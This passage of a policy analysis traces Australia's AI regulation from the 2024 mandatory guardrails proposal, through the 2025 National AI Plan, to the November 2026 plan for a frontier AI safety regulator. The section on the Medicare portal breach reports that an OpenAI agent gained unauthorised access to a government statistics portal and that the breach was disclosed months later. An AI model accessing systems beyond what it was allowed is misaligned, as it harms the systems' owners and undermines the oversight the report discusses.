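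The Tech Council's numbers concern the potential benefits of AI. In a statement published by Jones in *Neural Notes*, Kassabgi said regulation should not stifle an opportunity that "could help create up to 200,000 jobs by 2030". Kassabgi did not name a study behind the figure there or explain its assumptions about regulation. Measuring the guardrails' effect on jobs would require estimates of employment with and without them. The 200,000 figure is a single upper estimate, and it does not show how many of those jobs the guardrails would put at risk. It also does not subtract jobs that AI might remove. In a 2024 survey by Ai Group, 15% of businesses expected AI to increase their headcount, 23% expected a decrease and 62% expected no net effect.

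The estimate for generative AI that Husic cited at the launch has the same problem. His figure of A$115 billion was the top of a range that began at A$45 billion a year, according to a government news release reproduced in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*. The range comes from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council, and it also measures what AI might contribute, not how much regulation would reduce that contribution.

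The guardrails might not have reduced adoption. The department argued that low public trust was slowing adoption and that regulation would help. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) replied that once basic rules exist, adding more does not necessarily increase trust, which tends to grow as people gain experience with a technology. The University of Sydney had seen many businesses, including large ones, confused about what they were allowed to do, and thought a clear act would help them innovate. The Reserve Bank feared that a vague definition of high risk would deter cautious organisations from investing in AI, including for low-risk uses. A clearer threshold would make that less likely without weakening any of the ten guardrails.

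## How the government's position changed from 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the Australian government moved from proposing guardrails for all high-risk AI to relying on existing law, and then to planning a regulator for the companies that build the most advanced models. The Tech Council's position changed much less over the same period.

### The Senate committee and the Coalition's dissent

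The Senate committee on adopting AI, which Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired, published its final report in November 2024, less than two months after the guardrails consultation closed. Its first recommendation was a dedicated AI act for the whole economy, in line with Option 3. The committee also expected parliament to amend some existing laws, such as those on workplace safety.

The committee also wanted the act to define high-risk AI by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Tech Council and the Law Council had both supported this combination in the guardrails consultation. The Tech Council therefore agreed with the committee on how to define high-risk AI, but not on the act itself.

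The committee's third recommendation was to name general-purpose models on the list. It cited developers' market power and secrecy about training data, and reasoned that any firm able to build such a model could afford to comply. That reasoning is fair for Google, Amazon and Meta, which the committee had questioned, but a much smaller company can train a modest language model. The Tech Council's recorded support covers the mix of principles and examples but not this addition.

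The committee's members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, disagreed with much of this. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted an AI act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that an act would hold back the private sector when productivity was barely growing. They also opposed a recommendation to treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk. To show what was at stake, they cited forecasts of 200,000 new jobs and up to A$115 billion a year, the same upper estimates that Kassabgi and Husic had used in September.

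The two senators, however, called the government's inaction on AI a disgrace. A year later, Labor's policy on an AI act was closer to their dissent than to the report of the Labor-chaired committee.

### A new minister and new advice

Labor won the May 2025 election, and Husic lost his place in the ministry when the party's factions renegotiated their shares of it. Tim Ayres took over the industry and science portfolios and inherited the guardrails proposal.

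In August, the Productivity Commission advised in an interim report on data and digital technology that AI-specific law should be a last resort. Agencies would first review existing law for gaps and try to fill them with rules that apply to any technology. The Commission wanted the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until agencies had finished these reviews.

This resembles the Tech Council's argument, but the Commission does not represent companies, and it left open using the guardrails later. A weakness of its approach is that an agency reviewing its own statute may not notice something that no statute covers, such as a model developer that no sector regulator supervises.

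Labor MPs disagreed in public about how to regulate AI. Husic, by then a backbencher, argued for an economy-wide AI act, while ministers leaned towards relying on existing law. The argument coincided with the government's economic reform roundtable, a three-day meeting in August on raising productivity.

### What the National AI Plan did with the guardrails

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. In a joint ministerial release, *National AI Plan*, Ayres and Charlton presented it as a roadmap to an AI-enabled economy that would balance innovation with protection from risk.

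The plan ruled out an AI act for the time being. Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen (2025) wrote in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, an article for MinterEllison, that the government would instead consider where existing laws needed strengthening, with a focus on high-risk AI. The government had never put the ten guardrails to parliament, so there was no law to repeal, and it did not commit to making them binding by another route. Burrett and colleagues described heavy regulation as "paused", but warned companies that expectations about testing, transparency and oversight would keep rising.

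*Keep Australians safe*, the chapter on regulation in the Australian Government's plan, leaves existing agencies and regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields. A new AI Safety Institute would test models, monitor risks and give those regulators independent advice. The institute is fairly close to the expert body that the Tech Council proposed in 2023 as an alternative to a regulator.

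The plan rejected more than Option 3. Like Option 1, it relied on existing laws and regulators, but it left out the binding guardrails that even Option 1 would have imposed. The Tech Council's known objections in 2024 were to an overarching act and a single regulator, so the government dropped more than the council is known to have opposed in its submission. The outcome is closer to the view in officials' June 2025 brief for ministers that the current system was sufficient.

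Business groups welcomed the plan. The Business Council of Australia called it an important step towards a "once in a generation" economic opportunity, according to Accounting Times' *Business groups welcome National AI Plan*. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) also welcomed it, but urged the government to use existing laws to hold large technology companies accountable, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. In its *Media Release* (2025), Digital Rights Watch acknowledged some positive elements, including more power for regulators, but called them aspirations rather than commitments. It still wanted separate AI legislation.

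Two months later, in February, Smith (2026) reported that the Tech Council had called for greater consultation between government and industry about the impact of AI. Lucinda Longcroft, its director of policy and government affairs, said investors in data centres and other AI infrastructure needed regulatory clarity. Only 7% of technology leaders thought Australia was ready to meet future demand for AI, though that figure concerns readiness in general rather than regulation. The call for clarity suggests that dropping the AI act had not given the industry all the certainty it wanted.

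### Explanations for the retreat

The Greens senator David Shoebridge blamed industry lobbying for the retreat, and Digital Rights Watch accused the government of giving in to "Big Tech". The Tech Council had certainly lobbied, making two submissions and giving evidence to the Senate, and ministers' officials knew its view six months before the plan came out. The government then adopted a policy close to that view.

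Ministers may have reached their decision for other reasons. The Tech Council had opposed an AI act since 2023, but the government still included one among its options in 2024, so the council's opposition alone cannot explain why policy changed in 2025. Lobbying may still have mattered, since a new minister might have been more receptive to the same argument, and large companies could also lobby ministers directly.

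The Productivity Commission's advice fits the timing better. The Commission recommended a pause in August, and by December the government had stopped pursuing the guardrails and turned to existing law first, much as the Commission had suggested. But governments can ignore the Commission, so ministers may have used its advice to justify something they already wanted to do.

The government's economic aims, which were prominent in its AI plan, probably contributed to its change of position on mandatory guardrails. Accounting Times quoted Ayres as putting the economic opportunities of AI ahead of sharing the benefits and keeping people safe, and Burrett and colleagues also thought the government was prioritising investment, innovation and jobs. The change of minister removed the guardrails' main advocate from the government, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation because a decision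 of this size would normally need the support of other senior ministers.

The Commission's advice and the government's productivity goals are therefore the better-supported explanations for why the government dropped the guardrails, though neither excludes industry influence. The ACTU's reaction also shows that support for using existing law extended beyond technology companies. The June brief shows only that officials knew the Tech Council's views. Showing that the council changed the decision would require evidence such as cabinet papers or a minister's account of the reasons for it.

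### A partial return to regulation in 2026

In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the government still defended its reliance on existing law, calling established laws the foundation for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026). It gave the AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years and stated that the institute "will not be a regulator". It answered the committee's recommendations in themed groups and did not take up the proposed AI act.

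Policy began to shift on 15 July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards and a new Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. The government planned to bring supporting legislation to parliament in early 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). At this stage, the standards mainly covered infrastructure. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies and limit their water use. The government also considered stronger copyright protection for artists. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* promised a simple, consistent framework for large data centres and AI training.

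Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Baker McKenzie called the speech a course correction, and White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described a significant shift away from voluntary instruments. Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) presented the standards as building on the National AI Plan. Both readings are reasonable, because the government had returned to the idea of AI-specific legislation but had not revived the ten guardrails or proposed duties for every company that uses AI in a high-risk setting.

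Five days after the speech, the government published five consumer safety priorities. They included a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design their products to prevent harm, and a framework that would cover automated decisions by federal agencies but not by banks or employers. The framework followed from the royal commission into Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

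Parliament has already legislated a narrower duty for private companies. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. They must describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved (Australian Government, 2026). A general statement in a privacy policy is easier to provide than the direct notice that guardrail 6 would have required, but a job applicant is less likely to see it.

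### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) gained unauthorised access to a public-facing portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear in November whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

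This incident tested Australian law more directly than the overseas incidents in the 2024 proposals paper. It involved an AI developer rather than a business using someone else's product, and the government learned of it only when the developer chose to report it. That supports the department's earlier argument that existing law puts too few obligations on developers.

The 2024 guardrails might not have prevented the breach or sped up the report. They focused on testing and certifying products before sale, and on deployers reporting serious failures to developers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring so staff could stop training if a model used the internet improperly. This suggests that the agent was still in training, when duties tied to a product's release might not have applied.

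Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which parliament had set up in August, ran the inquiry. In early advice on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

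### The planned AI safety regulator

Albanese announced on 10 November that the government would establish an AI safety regulator and legislate safety and security standards for companies with the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. The companies would have to identify and manage serious risks, keep models secure during development and deployment, allow independent evaluations and quickly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists continuing disclosures about each company's safety and security framework.

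On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a review it had commissioned after the breach, and said it had accepted them all. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance. The review also suggested an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Accepting a recommendation to consider an offence does not commit the government to creating one. The government withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

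The November plan differs from the 2024 proposal in most respects:

| | Mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Planned standards, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers the duties | A system's intended or foreseeable uses, or its general-purpose nature | Developing or operating a frontier model; an incident triggers the duty to notify |
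| Who enforces them | Existing regulators under Options 1 and 2; an AI regulator under Option 3 | A new AI safety regulator |
| Legal status | Never put to parliament; not adopted in the December 2025 plan | Announced, with legislation planned for early 2027 |

The retailer that uses software to reject job applicants and the company that made the software would both have had duties under the 2024 guardrails. The November plan would cover either company only if it also developed or operated a frontier model. The plan might cover the overseas developer of the underlying model, but that developer's duties would concern safety and security. Existing law would still have to deal with whether the tool discriminates against women. The new standards therefore address part of the problem with developers, but not the department's wider concern about high-risk uses.

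The new duties probably wouldn't apply to most Tech Council members, for the same reason. Google, whose local arm was a founding member, builds frontier models, but many members adapt or use other companies' models. The planned regulator is a new agency. The council had called setting up a new agency "time-consuming and costly", but this one's remit is much narrower than the economy-wide responsibility the council opposed.

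That remit is not yet precisely defined. According to ABC News, the government's documents use "frontier AI" to mean whichever models are the most advanced at the time. This definition keeps the focus on the newest systems, but a model could lose its frontier status while becoming more widely used and no less dangerous. The legislation could instead set a fixed threshold, though it would need regular updates.

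The AI Safety Institute, rather than the regulator, would independently assess the models, according to Information Age. Its findings would support enforcement, but the institute could remain a non-regulator, as the government promised in April. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find capable people to test models and investigate incidents. The Tech Council had worried in 2024 that a single regulator would concentrate expertise in one place. Under the November plan, two federal bodies would need that expertise, in addition to the sector regulators that still oversee most uses of AI.

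The joint committee's final report in late November also backed a safety regulator and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It made more than 40 recommendations, none of which was yet law, Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported. The committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

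At the start of December 2026, the regulator still had no legal powers and the government had not said how large the penalties would be. Companies that use AI in hiring, lending or healthcare were still subject to existing law and voluntary guidance. The new privacy disclosures were due to begin on 10 December.
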